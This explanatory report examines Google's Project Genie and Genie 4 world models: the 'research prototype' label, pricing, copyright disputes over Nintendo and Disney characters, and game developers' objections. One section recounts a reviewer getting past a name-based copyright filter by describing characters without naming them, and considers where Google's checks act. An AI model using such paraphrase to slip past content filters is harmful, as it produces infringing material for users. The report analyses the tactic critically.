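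Google's staff acknowledged that Project Genie was unfinished. Fruchter said in *Google's AI helped me make bad Nintendo knockoffs* that Google did not yet expect people to use the tool daily as an "end-to-end product". He told Bellan much the same, but added that it already offered a glimpse of something that "can't be done in another way".

Some people in the games business agreed. Rebecca Liao, chief executive of Saga, told PocketGamer.biz's *Mobile Mavens* that the model impressed her, but she called it "an early experiment" and thought Google had made this clear by restricting who could use it.

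Fruchter's statement is a good answer to the charge that Google misled customers about quality, but it doesn't explain the price. Google's best defence of the price is that the $250 also paid for the rest of the plan. Subscribers did get one financial benefit from the label. According to Google's help page, worlds use no AI credits while Project Genie is an "early access research prototype". But someone who subscribed only to try Project Genie still paid $250 for one-minute visits.

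Players are used to buying unfinished games, which many studios sell in "early access". Buyers normally keep the game and receive the later versions, whereas someone who cancels Google AI Ultra keeps only the videos they downloaded.

Liao's argument is weaker than Fruchter's. Companies often launch ordinary products in one country first, and a high price more often signals a luxury than an experiment. If Google had invited volunteers or charged nothing, its restrictions would have made it much clearer that the tool was an experiment.

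The 60-second limit is better evidence that Google was running a test, because a company selling entertainment would want people to stay as long as possible. Fruchter told Bellan that Google chose one minute so more people could have a turn. He also said longer sessions would have added little to what Google learned, because the worlds were not yet very interactive.

Bellan described the release as part of an effort to gather feedback and training data, which is another reason to call it research. This supports the label but also strengthens Wilde's joke, because subscribers were paying Google while supplying it with research material. The label was an honest description of the tool in January, but it was odd to charge the participants.

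### What the label leaves open

The label warns users to expect faults, but Google's list of known problems is much more useful because users couldn't guess the specific faults from the word "experimental". On the help page, Google mentions characters that run backwards, a picture that gradually darkens, and streaming quality that drops when its servers are busy. Google also suggests pressing the space bar to regain control of a character who is running the wrong way.

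The rules may also change. *Google Project Genie lets you create interactive worlds*, a launch report, cautioned that testers might see different content restrictions over time. Google tightened one restriction shortly before Peters published his review. In its Labs FAQ, Google reserves the right to change its content policy with limited notice and to suspend accounts that repeatedly break it.

Calling a tool a prototype doesn't settle who is responsible for what it makes. A deceptive clip that a user posts is just as deceptive as one made with a finished product. Copyright and privacy laws also still apply while a company is experimenting. Rivas repeated the label when Peters asked why the tool would generate Nintendo's characters, but being a prototype doesn't change who owns them.

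Google's terms make API developers responsible for how they use generated content and how anyone they share it with uses it. Developers must also decide which safety settings and factual checks their app needs, although Google may review apps with looser settings. The terms include a disclaimer that Google's services include "experimental technology" and may produce inaccurate or offensive content. Calling the technology experimental can warn developers, but it can't determine what Google owes to someone outside the contract, such as a person whose house appears in a fake scene.

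Google does restrict some early releases. Under its *ADDITIONAL TERMS FOR GENERATIVE AI PREVIEW PRODUCTS*, which apply to its cloud business, customers may generally use a preview product only for evaluation and testing. They need Google's written permission to use it commercially or show its output to a third party. Google exempts several models from these limits.

Project Genie's label came with no such restriction on sharing. Google gave users a download button, and ScreenHub's *Google’s Project Genie AI game creation tool is already sparking copyright takedowns* observed that they seemed free to post whatever they made. A ban on sharing would have kept many clips off social media, including misleading ones. It would also have prevented Starling Lab from showing anyone what it found, so Google was probably right not to impose one. But without such a restriction, the label did little to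 protect people who never used the tool.

### How to report a bad result

Users can flag offensive results inside Project Genie. According to Google, they open the project, point at the clip, choose "Flag output" from the menu, select what is wrong and submit the report. They can also send general feedback through a separate menu item, with an optional screenshot.

Users file legal complaints separately, by choosing "Report legal issue" and then selecting the relevant Google product on a form. Project Genie isn't listed, so Google tells users to click "See more products", then "Other", and fill in the rest of the form.

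These tools work for the person who made the world, but the person with a complaint is often someone else. Suppose an adult makes an insulting scene from a photograph of a neighbour and posts the video. The neighbour can't flag the clip in Project Genie without access to the adult's project, and Google's instructions for legal reports also start inside the tool. The neighbour would have to find a general Google form or complain to the site that hosts the video. Even if Google deleted the original, copies on other sites would stay up.

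A public reporting page that accepted a link or an uploaded video would help, especially because Google could check the video for its SynthID watermark. Google also doesn't promise on the help page to answer reports within a certain time.

### Does the label still fit?

Google kept the "research prototype" label for months. In March, McHugh-Johnson (2026) repeated the January wording in *Create new worlds in Project Genie with these 4 tips*. When Google opened the tool to subscribers worldwide in May, Rivas and colleagues wrote that it was "still an experimental research prototype". Gangwar reported that Genie 4 began in October as a "research preview" for trusted testers.

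By November the wording had become vaguer. Google now describes Genie 3 and Genie 4 as world models in the "frontier research space", according to overfeed.news. That phrase describes the models, not the website that subscribers use. It is also easier to defend than "prototype", because companies do research on many products they already sell. In the same announcement, quoted in らぼまる's *Genie 4、Google AI Ultra対象ユーザーに提供開始* (2026), Google calls Genie 4 "our most realistic and interactive world model yet", which is how companies usually advertise a product.

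The worldwide rollout weakened Liao's argument, because Google had removed one of the restrictions that she thought made the tool's status clear. The rollout didn't by itself make the label wrong, since an experiment can have participants in a hundred countries, and in May the tool still had a one-minute limit and unreliable controls.

The API release is harder to reconcile with the "research prototype" label. Developers pay for Genie 4 by the second, so Google can no longer answer complaints about the price by pointing to everything else in the bundle. Under its terms, the API is for "professional or business purposes". After the January launch, Jacki Vause, chief executive of Dimoso, told PocketGamer.biz that Project Genie "can't be monetised", but since November developers have been able to build paid apps on its newest model.

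Google also learns less from these customers. Every Genie 4 developer pays for the API, and Google promises in its terms not to use paying API customers' prompts or results, including the generated worlds, to improve its products. It can still count errors and measure performance. In January Google said it wanted to discover what people would do with a world model, but that reason for calling the release "research" applies much less to the API.

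The limits on the API do look experimental. 凤凰网 reports that developers on the lowest paid tier can run two sessions at once, and those on the third tier can run ten. A popular game would need thousands. Google runs the service only from data centres in the United States, and the controls stutter noticeably if the round trip takes more than 150 milliseconds. Even on a fast connection, the picture takes 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to respond to a key press, or about 5 to 12 frames.

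Developers can also be billed for video that nobody watches. If a user closes the web page, Genie 4 keeps generating the world, and the developer keeps paying for it, until the developer's software sends a command to stop. If a user leaves 10 seconds into a two-minute session, the remaining video could cost the developer about $11.

"Experimental" still fairly describes both versions. "Research prototype" still roughly fits Project Genie, where people try out a model for a few minutes at a time, but it poorly describes the service Google sells to businesses, for which "early commercial service" would be more accurate.

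More precise warnings would help subscribers more than a better label. Google tells developers that Genie 4's picture and objects are most consistent for the first 45 to 90 seconds, so they can design apps around short sessions. A subscriber deciding whether to pay $200 a month would learn more from that figure than from the "research prototype" label.

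## Did Project Genie let users copy protected games?

In launch week, Project Genie let a reviewer make worlds that closely resembled Nintendo games, though it blocked one full of Disney characters. None of these worlds copied a whole game, because Genie 3 doesn't store rules or levels. Project Genie copied appearances, such as a hero's face and clothes and the surrounding landscape. US copyright law protects a game's artwork and distinctive characters as well as its code, so a one-minute clip can infringe even if there is nothing to do in it.

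### What Peters got the tool to make

The most detailed evidence comes from Peters's trials for The Verge, described in *Google's AI helped me make bad Nintendo knockoffs*. He first presents three worlds based on Nintendo games: *Super Mario 64*, in which Mario runs and jumps around 3D levels; the science-fiction series *Metroid Prime*; and *The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild*, whose hero, Link, explores a large open landscape. The games site Kotaku called the *Metroid* world an odd mixture of the third and fourth games in the series. Peters didn't think much of the results as games, but it was obvious what they imitated.

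But Project Genie wouldn't generate a world Peters based on *Kingdom Hearts*, a Square Enix series that mixes Disney characters with the publisher's own. He asked for a steampunk world of Disney characters with Donald and Goofy as sidekicks, and also named Jack Skellington, from *The Nightmare Before Christmas*, and Cloud Strife, from *Final Fantasy VII*. He didn't name the player's character, describing him only as a "spunky, anime teenager" with spiky brown hair and a blade like a key.

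Peters then replaced the names with descriptions. This time the preview image showed "dead ringers" for all four characters he had named earlier and for Sora, the hero of *Kingdom Hearts*, whom he had not named. Project Genie blocked him when he tried to enter the world.

Shortly before he published, Project Genie stopped letting him make worlds based on *Super Mario 64*. The stated reason was the "interests of third-party content providers."

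Bellan tested the tool the same week and couldn't generate anything that resembled Disney's characters or other copyrighted material. But Creative Bloq reported that, over the next two days, users posted clips in the style of Harry Potter and *Grand Theft Auto*.

### Where did the content filters act?

Nano Banana Pro draws the preview and Genie 3 the world, and Peters's results suggest that Google ran a check before each stage.

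The two *Kingdom Hearts* prompts described much the same scene and differed mainly in the names, but the first failed and the second produced a preview. A filter that checked for particular names would produce this result, because it would miss Sora when Peters only described him.

The second prompt failed after the preview but before the world appeared, so something else must have stopped it. Most likely, software examined the preview and recognised the characters. But Google could also have applied a stricter check to the text before starting Genie 3, or looked at the first frames of the world and stopped it before Peters saw them. Google hasn't explained which it does. On its help page, Google lists some reasons for failure but doesn't mention copyright by name.

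The second check, wherever it was, came too late to prevent an imitation, because Peters already had the preview and published it. A still picture of five recognisable characters is arguably a closer copy than a minute of unstable footage.

Mario and Link are about as recognisable as Donald Duck, so a general check for famous characters should have stopped the Nintendo worlds too. Google was probably checking for particular companies' characters, with Disney's covered from the start and Nintendo's not. The later Mario block fits this explanation. Peters had only had access that week, which was hardly enough time for Google to retrain Genie 3 not to draw Mario. Google probably just extended a filter, in which case the model could still draw him.

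News sites disagreed about how much Google had blocked. Glagowski, writing for Nintendo Wire, thought that Google had blocked Nintendo's properties in general. TechSpot reported that filters later blocked prompts in the style of both Mario and Zelda. Both were describing trials by Peters, who reported a block on *Super Mario 64* but not on Nintendo's other games, so the wider claims need other evidence. ScreenHub wrote that the tool appeared to have no specific guardrails against the use of copyrighted material. That can't be right, because Peters's *Kingdom Hearts* prompts were blocked, but it is an easy mistake to make from clips on social media, which show only the worlds that Project Genie generated.

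A filter that looks for names is easy to get around. In October 2026, Anthropic adopted a broader rule for Claude, its AI model, which can code games. According to *Claude Can No Longer Produce A 'Recreation' Of Existing Games* (Parker, 2026), the rule stops users from recreating a specific existing game "even if it is renamed or called original". A similar rule in Project Genie would cover Peters's second *Kingdom Hearts* prompt. But it would be harder to apply fairly than a name filter, because someone who asks for a spiky-haired teenager with a strange sword may like anime and not be trying to copy the game.

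### Google's replies, and the paraglider

Peters asked why he had been able to make worlds with Nintendo's characters. Rivas replied that Project Genie was "designed to follow prompts a user provides" and that Google was monitoring closely and listening to feedback. This doesn't answer the question, because the tool had rejected the prompt for the *Kingdom Hearts* world. Rivas didn't explain why Google had treated Nintendo's characters differently from Disney's.

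Rivas also told Peters that Genie 3 was "trained primarily on publicly available data from the web". Anyone can view publicly available data, but its owner may not have allowed companies to train on it. "Primarily" means that Google used some other data too. ScreenHub noted that Google hadn't specified which data sets it used.

The harshest criticism came a day after the launch, in Nintendo Life's *Google's 'Project Genie' Is Basically A Massive Plagiarism Tool* (2026). Nintendo Life wrote that Google had trained the tool, mostly without permission, on footage that users had uploaded to YouTube, but gave no evidence for this. The claim is plausible, since Google owns YouTube, which has an enormous amount of gameplay footage, but Rivas's statement didn't mention YouTube. Nintendo Life also wrote that it was "laughably easy" to make the tool produce infringing clips. This claim is based on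 Peters's trials, which support it for Nintendo's games but not for *Kingdom Hearts*.

"Plagiarism" is also not quite the right word, because it means presenting someone else's work as one's own, and Peters openly called his worlds knockoffs. The more serious charges are that Google copied games without permission to train the model, and that the model then produced copies.

When Link jumped in the *Breath of the Wild* world, he opened a paraglider, the cloth glider that players of the game use to float down from high places. This surprised Peters, who thought the model had probably learned the move from videos of Link jumping and opening the glider. Genie 3 only predicts what comes next, so if it had learned from many such videos, it would be likely to generate a glider after a jump.

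That inference is reasonable, but it rests on one event in one session. He didn't publish the Zelda prompt, so readers can't check whether it mentioned gliding or whether the preview already showed a glider. The model might have learned the move from another game with gliders, such as *Genshin Impact*. But DeepMind trained the first Genie model, presented in 2024, on public internet videos of 2D platform games, so it wouldn't be surprising if Genie 3 had learned from gameplay too.

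A simple test would be to put an unrelated character, such as a gardener, on the same cliff and press the same key many times. If gliders appeared often for Link and almost never for the gardener, the model had probably learned to associate them with Link in particular. This result wouldn't show which website the videos came from or whether anyone had given permission.

### Takedowns and Disney's letter

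ScreenHub reported that copyright holders were having some Genie clips removed from social media in the days after the launch. Shared clips showed Sega's Shadow the Hedgehog and Nintendo's Mario and Link, and many were still online when ScreenHub published its article. ScreenHub didn't name the copyright holders, so it's unclear whether they included Nintendo or Sega.

Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, a copyright owner can send a notice to the website that hosts a clip. A site that removes the clip promptly is generally protected from liability for what its users post. No judge reviews the clip first, so a removal is evidence that somebody complained, but not that a court would agree. The notice also doesn't restrict the tool that made the clip. ScreenHub expected game companies to struggle because subscribers could keep making and posting new clips.

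In December 2025, before Project Genie opened, Disney sent Google a cease-and-desist letter. The letter covered AI models such as Veo, which makes videos, and Imagen and Nano Banana, which make images, according to TheWrap's *Disney Sends Cease and Desist Letter to Google Alleging Copyright Infringement*. Disney demanded that Google prevent further infringing outputs and identify which Disney works it had used for training. It also accused Google of refusing to adopt protective measures that competitors already used, and said the infringement had "only increased" during the months Disney had been complaining.

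Google removed the AI videos that Disney had flagged, as HotHardware's *Disney Hits Google With Cease & Desist Claiming AI Copyright* reported. Google said it used "public data from the open web" to build its AI, much as Rivas later told Peters, and pointed to two controls it offers copyright owners. Google-Extended lets website owners tell Google not to train certain AI models on their pages. Content ID compares videos uploaded to YouTube with files copyright owners have supplied.

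Neither Google-Extended nor Content ID would help Nintendo much. Nintendo can use Google-Extended to opt out its own website but not the many other sites where players post footage of its games. Content ID works best on copies of existing recordings, but Genie 3 generates new frames that may not match any recording, even when every frame shows Mario.

Google may have blocked Disney's characters in Project Genie because of the letter. The timing fits, and Bellan mentioned the letter in her review, but neither she nor Google said it was the reason. If it was, the precautions were incomplete, because Nano Banana Pro still generated a picture of Donald and Goofy for Peters in late January.

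The reason Google blocked Mario is just as uncertain. Google may have acted because Peters had asked about it, because Nintendo had complained, or because it had planned the change anyway. The message about third-party interests is consistent with all three. Nintendo Life speculated about whether Nintendo's lawyers were already in touch with Google. Neither Nintendo nor Sega appears to have sued Google or made a public demand over Project Genie.

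Creative Bloq wrote that AI companies often release a tool as an experiment, then remove things when people complain. OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 allowed copyrighted characters in October 2025 until companies threatened legal action. Two months later, OpenAI and Disney announced a plan to let Disney+ viewers make videos with Disney's characters. Creative Bloq suggested that companies may do this deliberately to get attention and licensing deals. It offered no evidence that Google had planned this, and Google could have just overlooked Nintendo's characters.

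### Was it legal to train on the games?

A court would consider the training separately from the worlds that users make. If Google infringed copyright by copying gameplay videos to train Genie 3, blocking Mario afterwards doesn't undo it. A user's Mario world could infringe even if the training was legal.

A company normally has to copy a video to train a model on it. In the United States, the main defence for this is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original.

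Google could argue that it copied the videos to teach a model how scenes change, which is a very different purpose from entertaining players. Two June 2025 decisions about language models would help it. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but its keeping a library of pirated books was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for Meta, but largely because the authors had presented little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He thought that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Both are trial judges in California, so other courts don't have to follow their rulings.

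Nintendo would also have an argument that the plaintiffs in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* lacked, because Genie 3 produced a recognisable Link who could use his paraglider. The *Bartz* plaintiffs didn't claim that Anthropic's model had given users infringing copies of their books, and Meta's model could reproduce no more than about 50 words in a row from any of the books in *Kadrey*. Genie 3's version of Link makes it harder for Google to argue that the model learned only general facts about movement and light. Nintendo also sells interactive worlds, so it could argue that Google had used its games to build a competing product.

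If the footage came from YouTube, Google might argue that uploaders gave permission under the site's terms. But players who record themselves playing *Breath of the Wild* can't license Nintendo's rights in Link.

Google has revealed so little about the training data that it is hard to predict who would win a lawsuit, though a lawsuit could force the company to reveal more.

### Were the worlds themselves legal?

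Kotaku wrote that the Nintendo worlds weren't legal and took the block on *Super Mario 64* as a sign that Google's tool "knows" this. No court has ruled on Project Genie, though, and a company may block something just to avoid a dispute it might win.

Copyright protects distinctive characters, but not a genre, a general style or the idea of a game. Anyone can make a game about a hero who climbs mountains and glides off them. The worlds featuring Mario and Link are therefore much riskier than a world that only borrows the soft colours of *Breath of the Wild*. The *Kingdom Hearts* preview is risky for the same reason, even though Peters never got to explore it.

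Google could again argue fair use. The worlds lasted a minute and were barely playable, so nobody would buy one instead of a Nintendo game. But copyright owners also earn money by licensing their characters, and OpenAI's deal with Disney shows that AI companies will pay for licenses. Nintendo could say that free imitations damage that market, even if they are bad.

Even if a world infringes copyright, it isn't obvious who is responsible. Rivas's statement that the tool follows users' prompts resembles a common legal defence, although Rivas was answering a journalist and didn't present it as one. US courts generally hold a company directly liable only if it did something itself to make the copy. The owner of a photocopier, for example, isn't usually liable for what customers copy on it. But a photocopier's user has to supply the original, whereas Peters supplied only a description of a boy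 with a key-shaped blade and Google's models generated the rest of Sora.

Google could also be liable for its users' infringement, known as secondary liability. Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal are suing Midjourney, which makes an AI image generator, and the case may help settle when this liability applies. In March 2026 the Supreme Court limited secondary liability for internet service providers, and Midjourney asked a federal court in California to narrow the case as a result. The studios replied that Midjourney was misreading the decision and that they could still sue a company for intentionally promoting infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

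*Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) reports that the case was still going on in July, when Midjourney was demanding that the studios reveal how they use AI themselves. A decision for Midjourney on secondary liability would help Google, but it wouldn't protect Google from a claim that it made the copies itself.

A claim that Google promoted infringement looks fairly weak. In their launch post, Rivas and colleagues encouraged users to invent characters and worlds but didn't suggest imitating anyone's games, and Google blocked *Super Mario 64* by launch day. But the block also shows that Google can stop a particular imitation when it wants to, so it would be hard for the company to argue that it has no control over what users make.

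The copyright owners' strongest argument is probably that Google's tool generated their characters and that Google charged for access to it. This argument doesn't depend on whether training the models was fair use, and Peters's clips are good evidence for it.

### Do the filters work better in Genie 4?

Google says on its Genie 4 page that the model has "strict safety guardrails" consistent with its policies for other models. It doesn't mention copyright or Genie 4's training data there.

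Genie 4 is harder to filter than Genie 3 because users can change a world after entering it. Someone could start in an ordinary meadow, which would pass any check, and then ask for a plumber in a red cap. Google would have to check every instruction, and probably the picture too, since Peters showed that descriptions can get past a check on names. Sound is another problem, because a game's theme tune has its own copyright and a check on the picture alone wouldn't detect it.

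Google's prompt for the motorcycle clip shows how hard it is to decide what to block. It describes a shot from a "1995 Hong Kong indie romantic drama" in which two young lovers ride across a bridge at dawn. Google doesn't name a film, but the scene resembles the end of Wong Kar-wai's *Fallen Angels*, released in Hong Kong in 1995. The prompt is probably legal, because copyright doesn't protect a mood or the idea of a motorcycle ride. A filter strict enough to stop it would also block many harmless requests.

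Subscribers have been able to use Genie 4 only since 18 November, when Rivas and Kumar announced its release, and nobody appears to have published a test of it with protected characters. A subscriber could easily run one by repeating Peters's *Kingdom Hearts* prompts, first with the names and then without them, and then trying to add Donald Duck to a world already running.

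## What do people who make games object to?

Game companies own most of the characters that Project Genie copied, but the designers, artists and programmers who work for those companies had other objections. Some feared that they would lose their jobs to tools like Project Genie, or that the market would fill up with games nobody had really designed. Many also thought that a studio couldn't do much with the tool in its present form. If they are right, Project Genie can't replace a studio's staff, so the fear of job losses is mostly about later tools.

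### Will tools like this cost people their jobs?

Game developers feared losing their jobs even before Google released Project Genie. When DeepMind announced Genie 3, Digital Watch's *Game developers fear job loss as Google unveils Genie 3* reported that the model could create in minutes environments that developers used to spend weeks building by hand. The comparison is misleading, because Genie 3 produces only pictures of those environments, but it understandably alarmed people who build environments for a living.

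After the January release, TechRadar's *Google's new AI 'world model' is already hitting the games industry* (2026) warned of a loss of creativity and "more layoffs" if a tool like Project Genie becomes good enough to challenge real games. The article called Project Genie's current worlds "barely playable".

Game workers had reason to take even a conditional warning seriously. The Game Developers Conference (GDC), a large annual industry event, surveyed more than 2,300 people in the business shortly before the release. According to GDC's *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026), employers had laid off 28% of them in the previous two years, and 48% of those had not yet found another job.

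Only 6% of respondents affected by layoffs said their company had cited automation or AI as a reason. They could name up to three reasons, and 43% mentioned restructuring, 38% budget cuts and 38% market conditions. The 6% figure could understate AI's role, since employers choose which reasons to announce and "restructuring" can include replacing people with software. It could also overstate the effect of generative AI, because it covers every kind of automation. Axios' *The video game industry's new cheat code* (2026) traced the recent layoffs to a hiring boom during the pandemic.

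People could also lose work because of AI even if it does none of that work. A senior programmer in India told GDC that investors wanted quick returns from games so that they could "funnel it into the current fad", meaning generative AI. A reader commenting on GamingOnLinux's *Google's Project Genie experiment allows creating interactive worlds with generative AI* (2026) expected companies to use Genie mainly "as a threat against workers wanting decent wages". Neither gave evidence that this was happening widely, but both arguments would hold even if Genie never improved. Some workers do feel pressure to accept AI. An artist in Ukraine told GDC that AI was theft, but that refusing to use it would mean getting fired.

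Employers are more positive about the same tools. Strauss Zelnick, chief executive of Take-Two, which publishes *Grand Theft Auto*, said in remarks quoted by GamingOnLinux that the company had hundreds of generative AI pilots and implementations, which he expected to cut costs and free creators from mundane tasks. Karl Slatoff, the company's president, added that Genie "certainly doesn't replace the creative process" and that building worlds is a very small part of making a game. Take-Two's shares had just fallen, so its executives had a motive to play down the threat. The prospect of lower costs may not reassure staff, since wages are a large part of a game's budget.

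Genie's effect on jobs depends largely on whether studios use the time they save to make more games or to make the same number with fewer people. Pascal Clarysse, chief executive of Big Karma, told PocketGamer.biz that a successful Genie would help developers make "more games faster". That would protect jobs only if players bought the extra games, and Martine Spaans, general manager of the Dutch Games Association, told the same panel that there were already too many mediocre ones.

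Nobody appears to have publicly traced a layoff to Project Genie or Genie 4. The closest account in the GDC survey is from a director in Washington state who wrote of having lost a job, and of knowing countless others who had lost theirs to AI. The director named no tool and wrote before Project Genie opened. The lack of a documented case fits with how little studios can do with the tool, but it is only modest evidence that the tool has caused no layoffs, because ten months is a short time and a company that cuts its art team has no reason to announce which software made the cuts possible.

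### How hostile are game workers to AI?

GDC also asked, "What impact do you think Generative AI is having on the game industry?" Of the respondents, 52% answered negative, 30% mixed and 7% positive. Artists were the most negative (64%), followed by designers and writers (63%) and programmers (59%). Executives and people in business operations were more favourable, though only 19% of them thought the impact was positive.

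The share who thought AI was harmful was 18% in 2024 and 30% in 2025. GDC published this trend but warned against comparing years, because it had changed the survey and won't have reliable year-on-year data until 2027. In the 2026 survey, GDC asked people in different jobs different questions and tried harder to reach groups such as marketers and investors.

Those changes probably don't explain the whole increase. GDC gives a margin of error of three percentage points, and the negative share rose by 22 points in one year. Reaching more people on the business side should have made the results more favourable to AI, if it had any effect. The share who answered "mixed" also fell from 51% to 30%, so many people who once saw both good and bad in AI have probably turned against it. But the margin of error doesn't account for bias in who responded, and GDC acknowledges that it has too many respondents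 from North America and Western Europe.

The survey measures opinion about generative AI in general, not the effects of Genie. It ran from 4 November to 5 December 2025, according to GamesBeat's *State of Game Industry survey sheds light on layoffs* (2026), so it closed almost eight weeks before Project Genie opened. Respondents had tools such as ChatGPT in mind, which 74% of the AI users among them used for work.

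The 52% doesn't mean that half the industry fears being replaced, because it would also count people who dislike AI for other reasons, such as its electricity use. When GDC asked what guides people's decisions about using AI, more than 1,600 replied, and their most common concerns were where the training data comes from, how much energy AI uses, and the risk to jobs.

### Can a world that nobody designed be interesting?

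In PC Gamer, Wilde asked whether he would want the tool even if it worked perfectly and nobody objected to it. As a child he had wished the holodecks in *Star Trek*, rooms that simulate any scenario, were real, but he now doubted he would care about a story if he knew no person was "intending anything by it". He expected to get bored of asking for new Sherlock Holmes mysteries once the novelty wore off. He also hadn't given up the music he likes for AI-generated music.

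Chris Kerr, news editor of the trade site Game Developer, had raised a similar objection to the previous model, Genie 2. In *Google's latest AI innovation offers a putrid vision of game development* (Kerr, 2024), he mocked Google's boast that the model generated "plausible content". He wrote that developers don't aim to be plausible and that there is "intentionality behind every single decision" they make. For example, they might plan the layout of an open world to control its pacing, or use a building to tell part of the story.

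Oscar Clark, chief strategy officer at Fundamentally Games, gave PocketGamer.biz the example of a player who turns left while running from a horde of zombies and realises only later that there was no right turn. The environment artist arranged the scene so that the player would choose the only available route and feel clever for escaping. Genie 3's scenes aren't planned this way. If the player looks to the right, the model generates whatever would plausibly be there, which might be a wall, a street or a much better place to hide.

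Wilde considered the reply that people will use these models as tools, with a human author still in charge. He wasn't sure this would satisfy him, because a prompt is tiny compared with what the model returns. A full session of the January version came to about 1.3 billion pixels, or about 13 million pixels for each word of a 100-word description.

How much a person puts into a work is a poor measure of authorship. A photographer presses a button and the camera records millions of pixels, yet photographs can express a great deal, because the photographer decides where to stand and which of 200 pictures to keep. Someone who generated 50 worlds, threw away 49 and edited the last one would also have made real choices. Project Genie allows some of these choices, since users can edit the opening picture, but in January they had almost no control over the rest of the generated world.

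Wilde's doubt is also weaker when the user already cares about the subject. A parent who turns a child's toy into a world intends something by it, as does a person who makes a world as a joke for a friend. Will Luton, founder of Village Studio Games, expected tools that turn prompts into games to matter most for amateur creation like this, on platforms like Roblox where players make things for one another.

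The games analyst Joost van Dreunen argued in Premortem Games (2026) that even worlds made by established publishers lose their appeal. His example was Ubisoft, which has built many more or less historically accurate settings and is struggling financially. If skilled teams can't hold players' attention with a detailed world alone, a generated world will probably have trouble doing so too.

Spaans told PocketGamer.biz that she was "mind-blown and nervous", and that if making a game became this easy, the likely result would be even more mediocre games without a proper storyline or balanced gameplay. She hadn't been able to try Project Genie and was reacting partly to Google's marketing video. Project Genie doesn't make games, so it couldn't have had that result.

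Other AI tools could produce a flood of games. By August, people were building whole games by prompting language models, and Axios found that it can take many rounds of expensive prompting to get something that looks new or original. The cheapest games to make are therefore the least original, which is what Spaans feared. A flood of bad games would hurt good developers even if nobody liked those games, because players would have more trouble finding the good ones. In the GDC survey, 43% of respondents already named discoverability as a top factor in choosing where to release a game.

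Stuart De Ville, director of Fribbly Games, is concerned about studios putting AI-generated material into finished games without a person reworking it. He thinks this would lead to "visually competent but culturally indistinct games". He doesn't object to AI itself, which he sees as another of the shortcuts independent developers have always used, such as buying ready-made objects from asset stores.

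This is plausible because a model that has learned to predict what usually comes next will tend to draw a typical castle or forest unless someone asks for something else. Kerr saw this in Google's Genie 2 examples, which included a neon city and a man on a horse in a fantasy setting. De Ville's argument requires only that players notice a game looks like all the others, whereas Wilde's requires them to care who made it.

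### Why can't a studio just use the world it generates?

Suppose a studio is making a game set in an abandoned hospital. In a game engine, each person on the team can change one thing without changing the rest. A designer can widen a corridor where players keep getting stuck, a programmer can make one door open only for a player who has the key, and an artist can replace a rough model of a bed with a better one.

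A studio that used Project Genie to create a hospital would get a video of a walk through it, with no door that a programmer could attach a lock to. To widen the corridor, someone would have to change the description and generate the hospital again, which might change the wards too. Rebecca Liao of Saga argued in PocketGamer.biz that the worlds can't save production time on a game because they are "not exportable as code". She thought the tool was nowhere near a replacement for Unity or Unreal.

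Luton objected that AI tools don't give developers enough precision. Much of a game's quality depends on what developers call game feel, which is how the controls respond and how movement seems to the player. Developers get it right through many small adjustments. A designer might shorten a jump from 0.50 to 0.45 seconds, play the level again and decide on 0.47. Genie 3 stores no such number, so the designer could only ask for a slightly shorter jump, without being able to set its exact duration. Luton therefore compared making games with AI to "trying to play the violin while wearing padded mittens". He expected these tools to remain mostly for hobbyists unless generative AI changed a great deal.

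Genie 4 lets users type changes into a running world, but they still can't control the results precisely. One tester asked for a porcupine and got a row of them, which made a funny clip, but the same mistake with a guard would break a designer's level.

Clark pointed out that players learn their way around a game and rely on that memory when they return, which is impossible if the world changes between visits. He was also concerned about what happens after release, when many studios keep adding events and fixing faults for years. To do this they need enough control over the tools to repair one broken staircase without changing the others. He noted that Project Genie doesn't work inside a game engine, where the other parts of a game are.

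These objections apply to building a finished game out of Genie's worlds, and they matter much less to a team that hasn't decided what to build yet.

### What could developers use it for?

DeepMind doesn't claim that developers can build games with Project Genie. After speaking at GDC in March 2026, Alexandre Moufarek, the project's product lead at DeepMind, told the newsletter Game File that the tool was "not at all" at that stage. *We're Not at All in a Stage Where We Can Just Make* (Carcasole, 2026) reports that he described DeepMind as more interested in artificial general intelligence and in worlds for AI agents to explore. He still thought game developers should "play around" with the tool, and hoped it would help people imagine kinds of games they couldn't without AI.

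Clarysse told PocketGamer.biz that Genie could join the other tools developers use early in a project, when a team has many ideas and wants to compare them cheaply. Tom's Hardware's *Gaming market melts down after Google reveals new AI game design tool* also said it could save time before a team settles its level design. De Ville liked the idea too, because studios throw away a large share of what they make. He suggested using the tool to test a space or explore its mood and scale before starting expensive production.

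Many developers already test a level's layout with a greybox, a rough version made of plain shapes in their own engine. Indie Tooling's *Google's Pillowfort builds game prototypes you can export* (2026) points out that a greybox uses the game's own controls and physics, and that changing it costs nothing. Forty one-minute attempts at a scene would cost about $242 at the rate Google charges developers for Genie 4. Designers also learn more from a greybox about how a level plays. If a character can jump three metres, they can test whether a gap of 2.8 metres is exciting or just annoying.

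But Genie can show in about a minute what the hospital will look like at night, which a grey box doesn't. A team could walk through a gloomy version and a brightly lit one and then discard both, so it wouldn't matter that the building changed when someone turned round.

This is the best case for the tool, but it also brings back the question of jobs. Studios now pay artists to draw many of the pictures they later throw away. De Ville sees sparing skilled artists this work as a gain, and it would be for an artist with too much to do, but a freelance concept artist paid by the picture could lose income. If Genie in its present form does reduce anyone's work, it will probably be here, and the loss would be hard to see because studios don't announce the commissions they decide not to make.

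Developers were already using chatbots for some of this early work before Project Genie opened. In the GDC survey, 36% of respondents used generative AI in their jobs. Of those, 35% used it for prototyping (about 13% of all respondents), and only 19% used it to generate assets such as art (7% of all respondents). Developers were therefore more willing to use AI for rough versions than for material that might end up in the game, which is roughly the distinction De Ville makes.

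Wenfeng Yang, a games specialist who is now an investor, gave PocketGamer.biz the most enthusiastic view. Yang thought traditional developers should engage with these tools "rather than resist", by contributing their data and experience and continuing to train the models. People outside the industry could then make better and more personal work.

Yang's advice to try the tools is sensible, and developers who have used them will be better-informed critics. The advice to hand over data is much harder to accept. The benefits Yang describes go mainly to newcomers, while developers who hand over data would be training models that might compete with them. Many game workers already object to how AI companies obtain their data, and Yang didn't say what studios should get in return for providing it.

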